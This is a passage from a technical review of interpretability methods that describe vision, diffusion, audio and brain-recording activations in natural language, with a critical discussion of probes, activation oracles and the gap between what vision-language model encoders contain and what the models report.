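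Another test used a classifier trained on pictures, half of which had the correct label written in a corner. Its accuracy was 58.8 per cent on test pictures with random labels written on them, compared with 69.9 per cent on pictures without misleading text. MILAN's descriptions linked 300 of 1,024 units to text. Deleting 13 of them raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 points. The gain was 3.1 points when the researchers decided how many units to delete without using those pictures. Deleting units without regard to their descriptions raised accuracy by less than one point. This is much better evidence than a plausible description, because it shows that the units MILAN linked to text affected the classifier's answers.

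*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without training or human descriptions, using a set of unlabelled pictures and a list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP scores how well each word fits each picture, which gives every word a pattern of scores across the set. The unit's activations on the same pictures form another pattern, and the unit gets the word whose pattern is most similar. Labelling all units in five layers of a ResNet-50 took four minutes.

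CLIP-Dissect tested its labels on output units, whose correct names are known because each stands for one class. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.53, Network Dissection 0.30 and MILAN 0.28. CLIP-Dissect's score rose to 0.97 when the word list consisted of the class names, and fell to 0.37 when the pictures came from CIFAR-100 instead of ImageNet. So the method works well if the right word is on the list and the pictures resemble those the network learned from. Hidden units are harder to label because many match no single word. In the researchers' own check of 500 randomly chosen units, the label was a good match for 65.5 per cent. The researchers used the labels mainly to study how units connect, and found that units joined by a large weight usually represent similar concepts.

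### Querying a vision network through CLIP

CLIP already places pictures and text in one space. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, use this to query networks that never learned from text. For each picture x in ImageNet's training set, they calculate a vector f(x) with the network they want to explain and a vector c(x) with CLIP. They then fit a linear layer that minimises

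‖W f(x) + b − c(x)‖²

averaged over the pictures. No captions are needed, since both vectors come from the same picture. After that, the network's vectors can be compared with CLIP's vector for any phrase, such as "in a tree".

Self-supervised networks, trained on ImageNet pictures without labels, sorted pictures into 17 broad classes this way with 85 per cent accuracy. Most networks also recognised colours better than the larger CLIP model whose text vectors they used. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that networks learn far more concepts than their training requires. The linear layer is simple enough to make this plausible, for the same reason as in LiMBeR. It also has an easier task than the layer in LiMBeR, because it translates between two networks that both process pictures.

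The method can help explain why a classifier fails on new pictures. ImageNet classifiers do badly on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs taken in people's homes, and ObjectNet's pictures scored clearly higher than ImageNet's on similarity to "indoors". Moayeri and colleagues also reversed the process. They took the weight vectors that a classifier uses to score each class, mapped them into CLIP's space and had GPT-2 produce one word for each. For three networks, human raters judged the word relevant to the class in 92 to 95 per cent of cases.

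*Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes* (2026) uses such weight vectors as training data for connecting image encoders to text.

### What is visible and what decides

Text-to-Concept compares a phrase with everything the network encodes about a picture, so it may describe something that has no effect on the classifier's decision. For a photograph that a classifier labelled "cat", the top description was "cushions".

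*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) introduces TEXTER, which tries to describe only what led to the classifier's decision. TEXTER finds the six units that contributed most to the class's score and generates a picture that activates them strongly. The classifier processes this picture, a linear layer maps the resulting vector into CLIP's space, and TEXTER selects the closest of 130 candidate descriptions. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of these from the class name, and a vision-language model writes the other 30 from the photograph and the class name. For the cat, TEXTER chose "whisker spots".

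In another case, a classifier labelled a water snake as a stick insect. TEXTER's descriptions for "stick insect" included "slender antennae", which suggests that the classifier had mistaken twigs in the background for an insect's limbs. TEXTER also scored higher than Text-to-Concept, but the comparison clearly favoured TEXTER because it measured how well the descriptions matched TEXTER's own artificial pictures.

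The same researchers' next method, FaithTrace, drops the artificial pictures and measures a description's effect on the classifier. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, start from the classifier's vector z for a photograph. They find the direction v_t in which a small change to z would most increase its similarity to a description t, after mapping to CLIP's space. The influence of t on the score y_c for class c is then

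influence(t) = ∇y_c(z) · v_t

where v_t has length 1. A positive value means that moving z towards "orange plumage", say, makes the classifier more confident in its label. FaithTrace picks the descriptions with the largest values.

By this measure, Text-to-Concept's top description pointed away from the predicted class in 35 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the classifier. The rate was 25 to 63 per cent for TEXTER and at most about 4 per cent for FaithTrace. FaithTrace was bound to do well, since it selects descriptions by the same quantity. It also did best when the researchers moved z by larger amounts, but that test used the same directions.

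These directions may not match their descriptions. Descriptions drawn at random from the 130 candidates lowered the class's score in 62 to 86 per cent of cases, even though the candidates were written for that class. Some candidates, such as "distinctive chirping sound", describe things that can't be seen in a picture, but that seems unlikely to explain such high rates. But when Yamauchi and colleagues generated pictures from vectors moved towards "vibrant blue plumage", blue feathers appeared.

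FaithTrace's examples are useful for finding faults. It picked "glass aquarium" for a goldfish. For a jay that a classifier labelled as a little blue heron, it picked "wetland habitat", and most training pictures of little blue herons do show wetlands. Changing the background of the jay's photograph could test this explanation directly.

### Captions from a model's own decoder

If a vision network is part of a vision-language model, the model's own text decoder can describe the network's layers. *Visual Latent Captioning* (Haghighat, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) used this decoder to caption the activations at each layer of a model's vision encoder. A separate language model then searched the captions for objects, actions and colours. Captions from early layers described simple visual characteristics, and those from later layers described scenes with several objects. Actions first appeared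 in layer 18 in a prototypical form, which later layers refined.

This fits DeViL's results, but the decoder normally receives vectors from the end of the encoder, and DeViL's score of 4.7 shows how badly a describer can do on a kind of input it was not trained on. The encoder may therefore represent an action before layer 18, the first layer at which the decoder can read one. A probe trained separately on each layer could test this.

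### Why silence is weak evidence

A describer can only mention what its training or its list of candidates allows it to mention.

| Method | Trained part | Source of its words |
|---|---|---|
| DeViL | Translation transformer | 3 million web captions |
| TExplain | Perceptron | 14 million captions |
| MILAN | Captioning model and small language model | 60,000 human descriptions of units |
| CLIP-Dissect | None | A word list, matched by CLIP |
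| Text-to-Concept | Linear layer | The user's phrases, matched by CLIP |
| TEXTER | Linear layer, sparse autoencoder (a network that separates mixed features) | 130 generated descriptions per prediction, matched by CLIP |
| FaithTrace | Linear layer | 130 generated descriptions per prediction, ranked by influence |

Hernandez and colleagues collected their own descriptions because existing caption datasets cover only scene-level details of single pictures. DeViL learned from that kind of caption, so its transformer, like other connectors trained on captions, may never have learned to pass on details that captions leave out, such as the shape of a bill. A layer may therefore encode the bill even if DeViL describes the layer's content as "a small bird on the beach" or produces a blank heat map for "flattened bill". Methods that rely on CLIP have the same problem, because CLIP also learned from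 captions.

Lists of candidates have a similar effect. If a classifier recognises horses by a watermark, FaithTrace would probably still explain it in terms of manes or hooves, because a language model asked to describe horses is unlikely to suggest a watermark. MILAN's count of 142 face units is also best read as a minimum, because the researchers inspected only units whose descriptions contained one of their search words.

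Moayeri and colleagues' results on digits show that a failed text query is hard to interpret. Most of the networks they queried recognised digits only slightly better than chance. They suggest that the networks may not represent what distinguishes one digit from another, which is plausible because digits matter little for classifying ImageNet. But CLIP also struggled with handwritten digits, and the linear layer that mapped the networks' features to CLIP was fitted only to ImageNet photographs, so it may not have preserved differences between digits. A linear probe trained on labelled digits would show whether the information was missing from the networks or lost in the mapping. Asking a describer about the digit would not, because its answer would still depend on what it had learned to read from the networks' features.

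## Can one ask open questions about activations?

The conservation group could ask about the bill instead of waiting for a caption to mention it. DeViL accepts a query word but returns only a heat map. LLaVA answers full questions, but only about pictures processed by one particular encoder. Researchers have since trained language models to answer questions about activations inside other networks, including networks not designed to work with a language model.

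### Activations in the place of a picture

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) defines this task by analogy with visual question answering. A system receives activations and a question in ordinary language, and answers in ordinary language.

The researchers took their activations from language models, so they had no picture to check the answers against. They therefore created cases where they knew the answer. For example, they told a model to act like a pirate, asked it about the colour of the sky and recorded its activations. A second language model, the decoder, then learned to answer "How will the assistant speak?" with "Like a pirate" from those activations. OpenAI's o1-preview helped write 16,732 such examples.

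The decoder could answer just by reading the word "pirate" from the activations at that word's position. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues sometimes withheld the instruction's activations and supplied only those from the question about the sky. These still contain information about the pirate, because attention layers carry it forward.

Training the decoder makes a large difference. An earlier method, SelfIE, puts activations into a copy of the model that hasn't been trained to interpret them. SelfIE scored more than 75 percentage points lower than the trained decoder at identifying which famous person or character a model was pretending to be. Activations from a middle layer differ from word embeddings, so an untrained decoder often can't use them. DeViL had a similar problem with single layers until its training included them.

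### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a wider mixture of about a million examples. The mixture included the questions from LatentQA, yes/no questions such as "Is this statement true?", and a task in which the decoder had to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. Any text supplies the answers for this last task, so nobody has to write them.

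The oracle's prompt contains one placeholder, a question mark, for each activation, followed by the user's question. Let hᵢ be the oracle's hidden state at placeholder i after an early layer, and vᵢ the activation from the other model. The oracle then continues with

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

where ‖hᵢ‖ is the length of hᵢ. If the hidden state has length 10 and the activation has length 200, the rule shrinks the activation to length 10 before adding it. Activations from different layers can then enter on the same scale. An oracle for images would need something similar, since visual tokens are often much longer than text tokens. The cost is that the oracle can't use any information that the original length carried.

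In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The word did not appear in the text the model was processing, so the oracle could not have copied it.

Oracles also invent details and give vague answers (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, *Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026). Their answers don't indicate how certain the oracle is, according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026).

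### Training without an answer key

Most of this training depends on questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way around this with two language models. The first, called the verbalizer, writes a description z of an activation h. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and has to produce the activation again. Training minimises the average of

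‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The activation serves as its own correct answer, so nobody has to know beforehand what it contains. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when its description leads to a better reconstruction.

The result is usually given as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that returned h̄ for every description would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

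The method still needs some supervision. Untrained copies of the target model produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. This brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and the reconstruction training then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. For example, given a text about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king the text never mentions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the descriptions identify an activation rather than explain it.

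Training a verbalizer on an image encoder is attractive because it would not depend on what people write in captions. Training would reward mentioning the flattened bill if the bill changed the encoder's vector. But the loss depends on squared distance, so mentioning a detail that moves the vector only slightly would earn almost no reward, even if that detail separates two species. The verbalizer also selects what to describe, so a user can't direct it to the bill.

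### An oracle for unfinished pictures

Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, built an oracle for a diffusion model, a program that generates a picture from a text prompt by starting with random noise and removing some of it at each step. A diffusion model outputs pictures rather than taking them as input, so it is not a perception network. But its activations carry information about a picture in a form that people can't read, and the oracle's answers can later be checked against the finished picture.

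The target is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which takes 28 steps to produce a picture of 512 × 512 pixels. At each step, 24 blocks process a grid of 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches, with a vector of 1,536 numbers for each. Running the oracle with a placeholder for every patch would take a lot of computation, so the connector is a convolutional network that combines neighbouring patches. It halves the width and height of the grid twice, leaving 8 × 8 = 64 vectors of 768 numbers. These hold 49,152 numbers in total, one thirty-second of the original 1,572,864. A linear layer then widens each vector to 4,096 numbers for the language model, Llama-3.1-8B. Each resulting token corresponds to roughly 64 × 64 pixels in the finished picture.

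The diffusion oracle replaces the placeholder instead of adding to it. If pᵢ is the connector's i-th output and hᵢ is the placeholder's embedding, Llama receives

h′ᵢ = ‖hᵢ‖ pᵢ / ‖pᵢ‖

For the training data, Yamamoto and colleagues generated 500,000 pictures from 500,000 prompts and recorded activations at steps 6, 13 and 21, in an early, a middle and a late block. GPT-5.6 Luna then wrote up to five question-answer pairs per picture, about 2.5 million in all. The researchers call questions about things the prompt specifies, such as what a person is repairing, PromptQA, and questions about details it leaves open ImplicitQA. For example, the prompt "capital letter a" doesn't determine the letter's colour, which was dark green in the finished picture. To remove questions with obvious answers, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna guess the answers without the prompt or the picture, and discarded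 about 89,000 pairs whose answers it guessed correctly with enough confidence.

They trained a separate oracle for each of the three steps. Training changed the connector's 29.6 million weights and 167.8 million weights they added to Llama, whose original weights stayed frozen. For the first 1,000 training steps, only the connector changed, so that Llama would not learn to ignore the placeholders while they were still uninformative. Most of the trained weights are on the language model's side, whereas LiMBeR trains only a single matrix.

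### What the oracle answered correctly

The tests used 1,000 new prompts, with 3,000 questions of each kind. One comparison gave the question to a vision-language model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, along with the half-finished picture. To produce that picture, the program subtracts all the noise that the diffusion model currently predicts:

ẑ₀ = (z_t − σ_t ε) / α_t

where z_t is the noisy picture in compressed form, ε is the predicted noise, and σ_t and α_t are the known proportions of noise and picture at step t. Two further comparisons gave the oracle no activations, or activations shuffled between the questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at step 6, as judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash.

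| Input | PromptQA | ImplicitQA |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, no activations | 12.2 | 35.9 |
| Oracle, shuffled activations | 22.2 | 37.5 |
| VLM, half-finished picture | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Oracle, correct activations | 55.3 | 66.6 |

The oracle scored 29 points higher on ImplicitQA and 33 points higher on PromptQA when given the right activations instead of the wrong ones. It also beat all three alternatives at steps 13 and 21, where GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge. Its lead over the VLM was especially large at the early steps.

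More than a third of the ImplicitQA answers were correct without any activations, despite the filter against guessing. A single correct answer about an unfinished picture is therefore weak evidence that the oracle read the answer from the activations.

Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the activations contain readable information about the final picture before that information is visible in the half-finished one. That seems likely, since the details in their examples were blurred or missing at step 6. But the comparison with the VLM probably exaggerates the difference, because the VLM was a ready-made model, while the oracle was trained on millions of questions of the same kind at the same step. A VLM trained on half-finished pictures might do much better.

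The oracle might also have been reading the prompt from the activations and guessing the rest. To check this, the researchers gave the prompt to a language model, and gave the prompt and the half-finished picture to the VLM. Both scored about 80 to 90 per cent on PromptQA, far above the oracle, because the prompt contained the answers. But the oracle did better than both on ImplicitQA at every step, so it must have extracted information from the activations beyond the prompt.

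GPT-5.6 Luna both wrote the training answers and judged the main results, so it could have favoured answers in its own style. At step 6, its verdicts on the oracle agreed with Gemini's in more than 90 per cent of cases, but nobody has compared either judge's verdicts with people's. The researchers tested only one diffusion model.

### Which properties become readable first

Yamamoto and colleagues sorted the ImplicitQA questions into 12 categories and compared the oracles' accuracy at steps 6, 13 and 21. After step 6, accuracy rose only a little for questions about the arrangement and presence of objects, the lighting and the camera's viewpoint. It rose much more for questions about textures, the exact identity of objects, clothing, hair and colours. Accuracy on colour and material improved mainly between steps 6 and 13, and accuracy on the number of objects improved mainly between steps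 13 and 21. Accuracy on PromptQA stayed roughly constant.

The diffusion model seems to determine a picture's layout before its details. For the prompt "a wading bird on a mudflat", an oracle at step 6 could probably report where the bird stands and how the light falls, but would be less reliable about its species.

But guessing may explain part of this pattern. Questions about presence are usually yes/no questions, and the instructions to GPT-5.6 Luna mostly ruled out asking about absent objects, so an oracle that answered "yes" would often have been right at any step. The researchers also acknowledge that low accuracy may mean only that the oracle can't read the detail.

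Each oracle was less accurate at steps farther from the one it was trained on, so a user would need several oracles to follow a whole generation. Training one took more than eight days on a single graphics processor.

### Steering a picture through the oracle's answers

If the oracle relied on accidental patterns in the activations, changing the diffusion model to produce a different answer should not change the picture in the matching way. Yamamoto and colleagues tested this by adding a small set of trainable weights to the diffusion model. For a pencil sketch, one of their three questions was "What medium is the image made in?", with "Pencil." as the desired answer and "Photography." as the undesired one. Training minimised the average over the questions of

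log(1 + exp(ℓ(undesired) − ℓ(desired)))

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the oracle assigns to an answer. The loss is 0.69 when both answers are equally likely and approaches 0 as the desired one becomes much more likely. A second term kept the oracle's answers to general questions, such as what the main subject is, close to the original ones.

The tests covered eight attributes, including watercolour, sepia, rain and golden-hour light, with 32 prompts for each. GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the picture had the attribute. A drastic change to the scene could also produce the attribute, so the researchers limited the average difference between the old and new pictures, measured with the DreamSim similarity score. They compared the oracle with the same procedure run through a VLM that read the half-finished picture. They also compared it with Concept Sliders, an existing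 method that learns from a pair of text phrases.

| Limit on image change | VLM | Concept Sliders | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.406 |
| 0.4 | 0.273 | 0.566 | 0.676 |
| 0.5 | 0.312 | 0.758 | 0.812 |

At the tightest limit, the oracle had the highest success rate for seven of the eight attributes. For watercolour, it succeeded in 84 per cent of pictures, compared with 28 per cent for the VLM. The exception was a minimal composition with a plain background, where the oracle reached 31 per cent and Concept Sliders reached 44 per cent. With a looser limit, Concept Sliders nearly matched the oracle. All the rates may be slightly high, because the researchers tuned each method's strength on the same prompts they used for the final scores.

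This is better evidence than accuracy alone because it suggests that the oracle reads information the diffusion model uses. However, most attempts still failed at the tightest limit.

The oracle also helped to find the parts of the diffusion model that control an attribute. The researchers generated pairs of pictures from prompts that differed in one respect, such as a red door or a blue one. They then estimated how much each of 1,375 components contributed to the change in the oracle's answer at step 6, multiplying the difference in the component's output by the rate at which the answer changed with that output. Swapping the outputs of the four highest-scoring components from one generation into the other changed the attribute in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for components chosen through the VLM and 8 per cent for random ones. Swapping 32 components chosen through the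 oracle changed the attribute in 86 per cent of cases.

One component, an ordinary layer in the first block, scored highly for every attribute, so a high score does not show that a component is specific to one attribute, such as door colour. In a further test, the researchers trained only eight components at a time. The target attribute appeared in 34 per cent of pictures when they trained the eight chosen for it, and in 17 per cent when they trained eight chosen for a different attribute.

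Yamamoto and colleagues describe a similar reader that Dahary and colleagues built independently. It takes activations from the positions of the prompt's words instead of the picture's patches. Dahary and colleagues found that at early steps these activations also contain a good deal of information about the final picture. They mainly trained the connector, which makes the information easier to attribute to the diffusion model, but they used only questions about pictures of a single person.

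### A question as a linear probe

If the network under study is already part of a vision-language model, a separate oracle may be unnecessary. de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, turn a question into a linear probe by approximating what the model's own language component does with it. They take a fixed question, such as which word best describes an object's colour, and calculate how the language model's activations just before the answer would change with small changes to the object's visual tokens. Averaged over a few pictures, these rates of change form a matrix J. The score for a word w is then

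score(w) = u_w · J(v̄ − v̄₀)

where v̄ is the average of the visual tokens that cover the object, v̄₀ is the average of v̄ over the example pictures, and u_w is the word's row in the output matrix. This is the logit lens with an extra matrix that depends on the question. The same visual tokens can give "yellow" with one question and "metallic" with another, whereas the embedding lens mostly gives the object's name.

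Nobody has to label the example pictures, because J comes from the model itself. With 16 examples, the method picked the right colour out of four in 72.5 per cent of cases, compared with 55.0 for a trained linear probe and 90.0 for the complete model. The trained probe did better on object names, 86.8 to 78.7. For colours that did not appear in the example pictures, the method scored 51.2 per cent and the embedding lens 25.5. A trained probe can't name such colours, because it only has the categories it was trained on.

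So a single matrix reproduces a large part of how the language model answers a question about colour, but clearly not all of it.

### Questions about brain recordings

*Brain-language fusion enables interactive neural readout and in-silico experimentation* (Bosch, Anthes and colleagues, 2025) applies much the same design to human brain scans. Its system, CorText, uses scans recorded while participants looked at thousands of photographs from COCO. The researchers divided each scan into 100 regions. For each region, a small perceptron, which they call a brain tokenizer, converts that region's activity into a vector for Llama-3.1-8B. The vectors are placed before the question, like visual tokens. As with LLaVA, the first stage of training left nearly all of the language model unchanged, and the second tuned it lightly. Each participant needed a separate system.

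For the first participant, the most common CLIPScore of CorText's captions was 0.81. A version trained on shuffled scans reached 0.46 and tended to repeat roughly the same sentence. Bosch and colleagues compare the 0.81 with an average of 0.87 for human captions, but this compares the peak of one distribution with the mean of another. A supplementary table lists 0.647 for the same participant and 0.376 for the control. CorText also did better than its controls on questions about object positions, parts of a scene and object counts.

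Its mistakes resembled BEiT's. It confused surfers with skateboarders or skiers. When the researchers removed all zebras from the training data, it described a zebra as a horse or giraffe. Yet when they asked it to choose between "zebra", "airplane" and "surfer", it chose correctly every time it gave a valid answer. The question supplied a word that the captions had lacked. But any system that detects a large animal can rule out an airplane and a surfer, so the result doesn't show that the scans distinguish zebras from horses. A choice between "zebra" and "horse" would have been more informative.

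Bosch and colleagues also changed the scans before giving them to CorText. When they increased the recorded activity at the one per cent of points on the brain's surface that respond most selectively to faces, captions of scenes without people mentioned people more often. Reducing the activity made captions of scenes with people mention them less often. This shows that CorText relies on recorded activity in face-selective areas when it reports people. It can't show that the participant's brain uses those areas in the same way, because the researchers changed only the recording.

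The diffusion oracle and CorText both learned from answers about a picture rather than about the activations. If a participant did not notice the bird in the corner of a photograph, the training answer could still mention it. Training then rewards the system for guessing from the rest of the scene that a bird was there.

### Questions about sound

In a typical audio system, an encoder converts a recording into vectors at a fixed rate, and these enter the language model before the written question. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) applied the logit lens at the audio positions of Qwen3-Omni, which accepts speech and other sounds. The answer to a spoken question became readable there before the model produced any words. This signal was absent at the input, appeared about a tenth of the way through the layers, and was clearest between 35 and 80 per cent of the way through. To check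 that the words came from the sound, the researchers kept the text the same and replaced only the recording. They also swapped activations between runs and found that the model used this information for its answer.

The model's answers drew on more than the spoken words. From the recording, it represented the source of a sound, a speaker's role or an emotion, but it lost these details and gave fewer correct answers when it received its own caption of the clip instead. A direct question can therefore recover details that a caption leaves out.

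Training on text alone may leave some of this information unused. *Continuous Audio Thinking for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) inserts extra positions between the audio and the answer, and trains the activations there to match those of several specialised audio models. This training favours activations that keep acoustic details the written answers don't require.

*AdaLoop* (2026) changes the connector instead. It replaces a linear map with a block that uses the question while processing the audio vectors and repeats until a learned signal stops it. The connector can then select the information relevant to a particular question, which a fixed set of learned queries can't do. But words read from these vectors may partly reflect the question, as can happen when a question comes before a picture.

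## What is encoded but not reported?

A probe can often recover a detail from an encoder even though the complete system gets it wrong when asked. The size of this reporting gap is

reporting gap = accuracy of a probe on the encoder − accuracy of the system's answers in words

If a probe identifies the bird in 92 per cent of photographs and the system names it in 27 per cent, the 65-point gap may overstate how much information is lost between the encoder and the answer. Part of the gap may come from the comparison itself, because researchers train the probe on labelled examples and often give it the relevant location.

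*Vision language models are blind* (2024) found that the models it tested failed at simple questions, such as whether two circles overlap, even though linear probes on the encoders of two of them recovered enough information to answer. Tong and colleagues had traced failures of vision-language models to blind spots in the CLIP encoder in *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024). If encoder blind spots explained these failures too, the probes should also have done badly.

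### Three measurements in one system

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, measured accuracy after the encoder, after the connector and in the final answer. At the first two points, they averaged the vectors across the whole image and trained a linear probe on the average. For the final answer, they asked questions such as "What is the central object in the image?" and listed the choices in the prompt. A program matched each reply to the closest choice, so differences in wording hardly mattered. The table shows percentage accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5.

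| Task | Encoder (probe) | Connector (probe) | Text answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 98.0 | 97.5 | 93.6 |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1 | 88.0 | 27.3 |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 |
| Left, right, above or below | 50.2 | 51.0 | 63.0 |

On breeds and species, the connector lowered scores by only about four points, and the answers scored another 61 points lower. The gap for counting was much smaller. Pang and colleagues (2026) trace the counting problem to the step that turns visual information into a number word.

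Two controls make the result on breeds and species more convincing. A probe trained on shuffled dog labels scored below 5 per cent. Without pictures, Vicuna, LLaVA-1.5's language model, scored 7.7 per cent on birds and 11.6 per cent on dogs, and chance was 6.6 per cent. With pictures, LLaVA-1.5 scored 34.6 per cent on birds and 19.9 per cent on dogs, so it used the pictures, but not nearly as well as the probe.

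Chandhok and colleagues also trained a probe on the language model's averaged output vectors. For LLaVA-1.5 it reached only 30.0 per cent on breeds and species, so those averages did not hold the species in a form the probe could reliably read. For InstructBLIP on birds, by contrast, the probe scored 60.7 per cent, while the model's text answers scored 13.0. InstructBLIP's gap on birds was also larger, 79 points against 58 for LLaVA-1.5, and more than half of it seems to arise between the output vectors and the text answer.

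In LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, increasing the language model from 7 billion to 34 billion weights raised accuracy on dog breeds from 31.0 to 49.4 per cent. The encoder probe's accuracy stayed near 91 per cent, still more than 40 points above the larger model's.

Chandhok and colleagues suspect that the training data caused the gap. Only 0.17 per cent of LLaVA's 665,000 tuning examples, or about 1,100, concerned dog breeds, so the connector and the language model would have had little chance to learn which breed name goes with which visual tokens. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by adding breed examples.

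### The probe's head start

A probe for dog breeds is trained on labelled photographs of the breeds in the test, while the language model gets only their names. Listing the names in the prompt removes the need to recall them, but the model must still connect each name to visual tokens that encode the breed's appearance. A model trained on a lot of text about the spoon-billed sandpiper might still be unable to match the name to the visual tokens for a flattened bill.

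Chandhok and colleagues' results for CLIP give a rough idea of how much labelled examples help a probe. CLIP can classify a picture without them by comparing the picture's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a" followed by each name. It scored 77.5 per cent on breeds and species this way, compared with 94.5 per cent for a probe on its encoder, so labelled examples added about 17 points. LLaVA-1.5 also uses a CLIP encoder, but its answers scored 50 points lower than CLIP's phrase matching.

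Most of the gap remains when neither system gets labelled examples of the test categories. But CLIP's text encoder learned from captioned pictures alongside its image encoder, and some of the captions presumably named breeds and species. LLaVA-1.5's language model had far fewer chances to learn which names go with which images. Its low score may be due more to this lack of training than to a general inability to use visual detail.

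### When the answer beats the probe

Spatial relations reverse the pattern in the table: the models' answers are more accurate than the probes. The larger LLaVA-1.5 did better still, answering 74.0 per cent correctly, compared with 50.5 per cent for the encoder probe. Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the encoder loses information about how objects are arranged, as Tong and colleagues would expect, and that relevant training data lets the language model partly compensate. They estimate that about 35 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's tuning data involves spatial relations, compared with 0.2 per cent of the captions used to train one version of CLIP.

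But the reversal occurred only in LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-NeXT's answers scored 37.6 per cent and its encoder probe scored 49.8 per cent, and the two BLIP systems' answers also scored lower than their probes.

The probe's score of 50 per cent is more likely due to its input than to the encoder. Vicuna scored 25.6 per cent on these questions without pictures, which is about chance, so LLaVA-1.5 must have got the positions from its visual tokens. It receives the tokens in order, one for each patch. The probe received only their average, which discards the order and keeps position only as far as the individual vectors contain it, so its score is not evidence that the encoder lost the arrangement.

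*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) similarly warns that when one of its probes scores no better than chance, the probe has recovered little from the averaged vectors, but the information may still be there. The chance score was estimated by retraining each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers. The paper's measurements include the image encoders of two 2026 models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma4 31B.

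### Depth and matching points

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on six tasks that depend more on vision than on names, including judging depth and finding corresponding points in two pictures. In the point-matching task, one picture has a marked point, and the system has to say which of four labelled points in the other picture corresponds to it. The models often answered close to chance, although a direct readout of their own encoders did well.

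Fu and colleagues then tested three explanations. If visual information decayed on its way through the system, probes on later layers should be less accurate, but accuracy was about the same at every layer as at the encoder. If the wording of the question were the problem, a better prompt should help, so they added one to ten trained vectors to the prompt. Accuracy rose slightly and mostly levelled off after one to five vectors. Finally, they tuned the encoder, the connector and the language model separately. Tuning the language model improved accuracy most. It also did most to reduce the models' tendency, inherited from text, to give multiple-choice answers similar to those they gave without a picture.

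They conclude that the bottleneck is how the language model uses visual information. The tuning result supports this less strongly than the layer-by-layer probes do, because the language model is usually the largest part and so has the most room to learn a new task.

*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information for segmentation, or separating objects from their surroundings, built up over the first two-thirds of the language model's layers and then dropped steeply. The drop may do little harm if the relevant information has already reached the positions that produce the answer.

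### Attention to the right region

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, examined the models' attention instead of training probes. They used pictures in which people had boxed the evidence for an answer, such as a line on a receipt. The later layers of several models gave more attention to patches inside the box than outside it, even when the model answered incorrectly.

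Attention shows where a model draws information from, but a model can attend to the right line of a receipt and still misread the digits. In one of Liu, Chen and colleagues' examples, a model added "nano receiver" to the brand name "logitech", probably because the two often occur together in text. Here a learned word association seems to have overridden the image. Other errors in their data could just as well occur because the model attends to the right place but captures too little visual detail.

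They also tried to make the models use this evidence. They first used about 100 examples to find the tenth of the layers whose attention best matched the boxes. For a new question, they averaged the attention from those layers into a mask e, smoothed it, and darkened the rest of the picture:

new pixel = (α + (1 − α)e) × old pixel, with α = 0.5

A patch with a mask value of 1 keeps its brightness, and a patch with a value of 0 loses half of it. The model then answers from the altered picture. On four tests that involve reading text in pictures, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 5.67 percentage points on average across eight models. Prompting the models to attend to the evidence changed their scores by less than one point in either direction.

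The improvement does not show that the original visual tokens contained the answer, because the encoder processes the altered picture again and may produce better vectors for the highlighted text. For four of the eight models, including the one with the largest gain (from 38.5 to 49.6 per cent), the researchers had to use masks from a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, because of technical problems. Those four results can't show that a model had located the evidence itself. The other four models, which supplied their own masks, gained between 4.6 and 6.5 points.

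### Answers that stay the same

Genpei Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, changed the evidence and checked whether the answer changed too. A detector finds the region that the question asks about, and the program blurs it. The sensitivity index compares the probabilities p(w) that the model gives to each possible next token w with the probabilities p′(w) after blurring:

sensitivity = Σ_w p(w) log(p(w) / p′(w))

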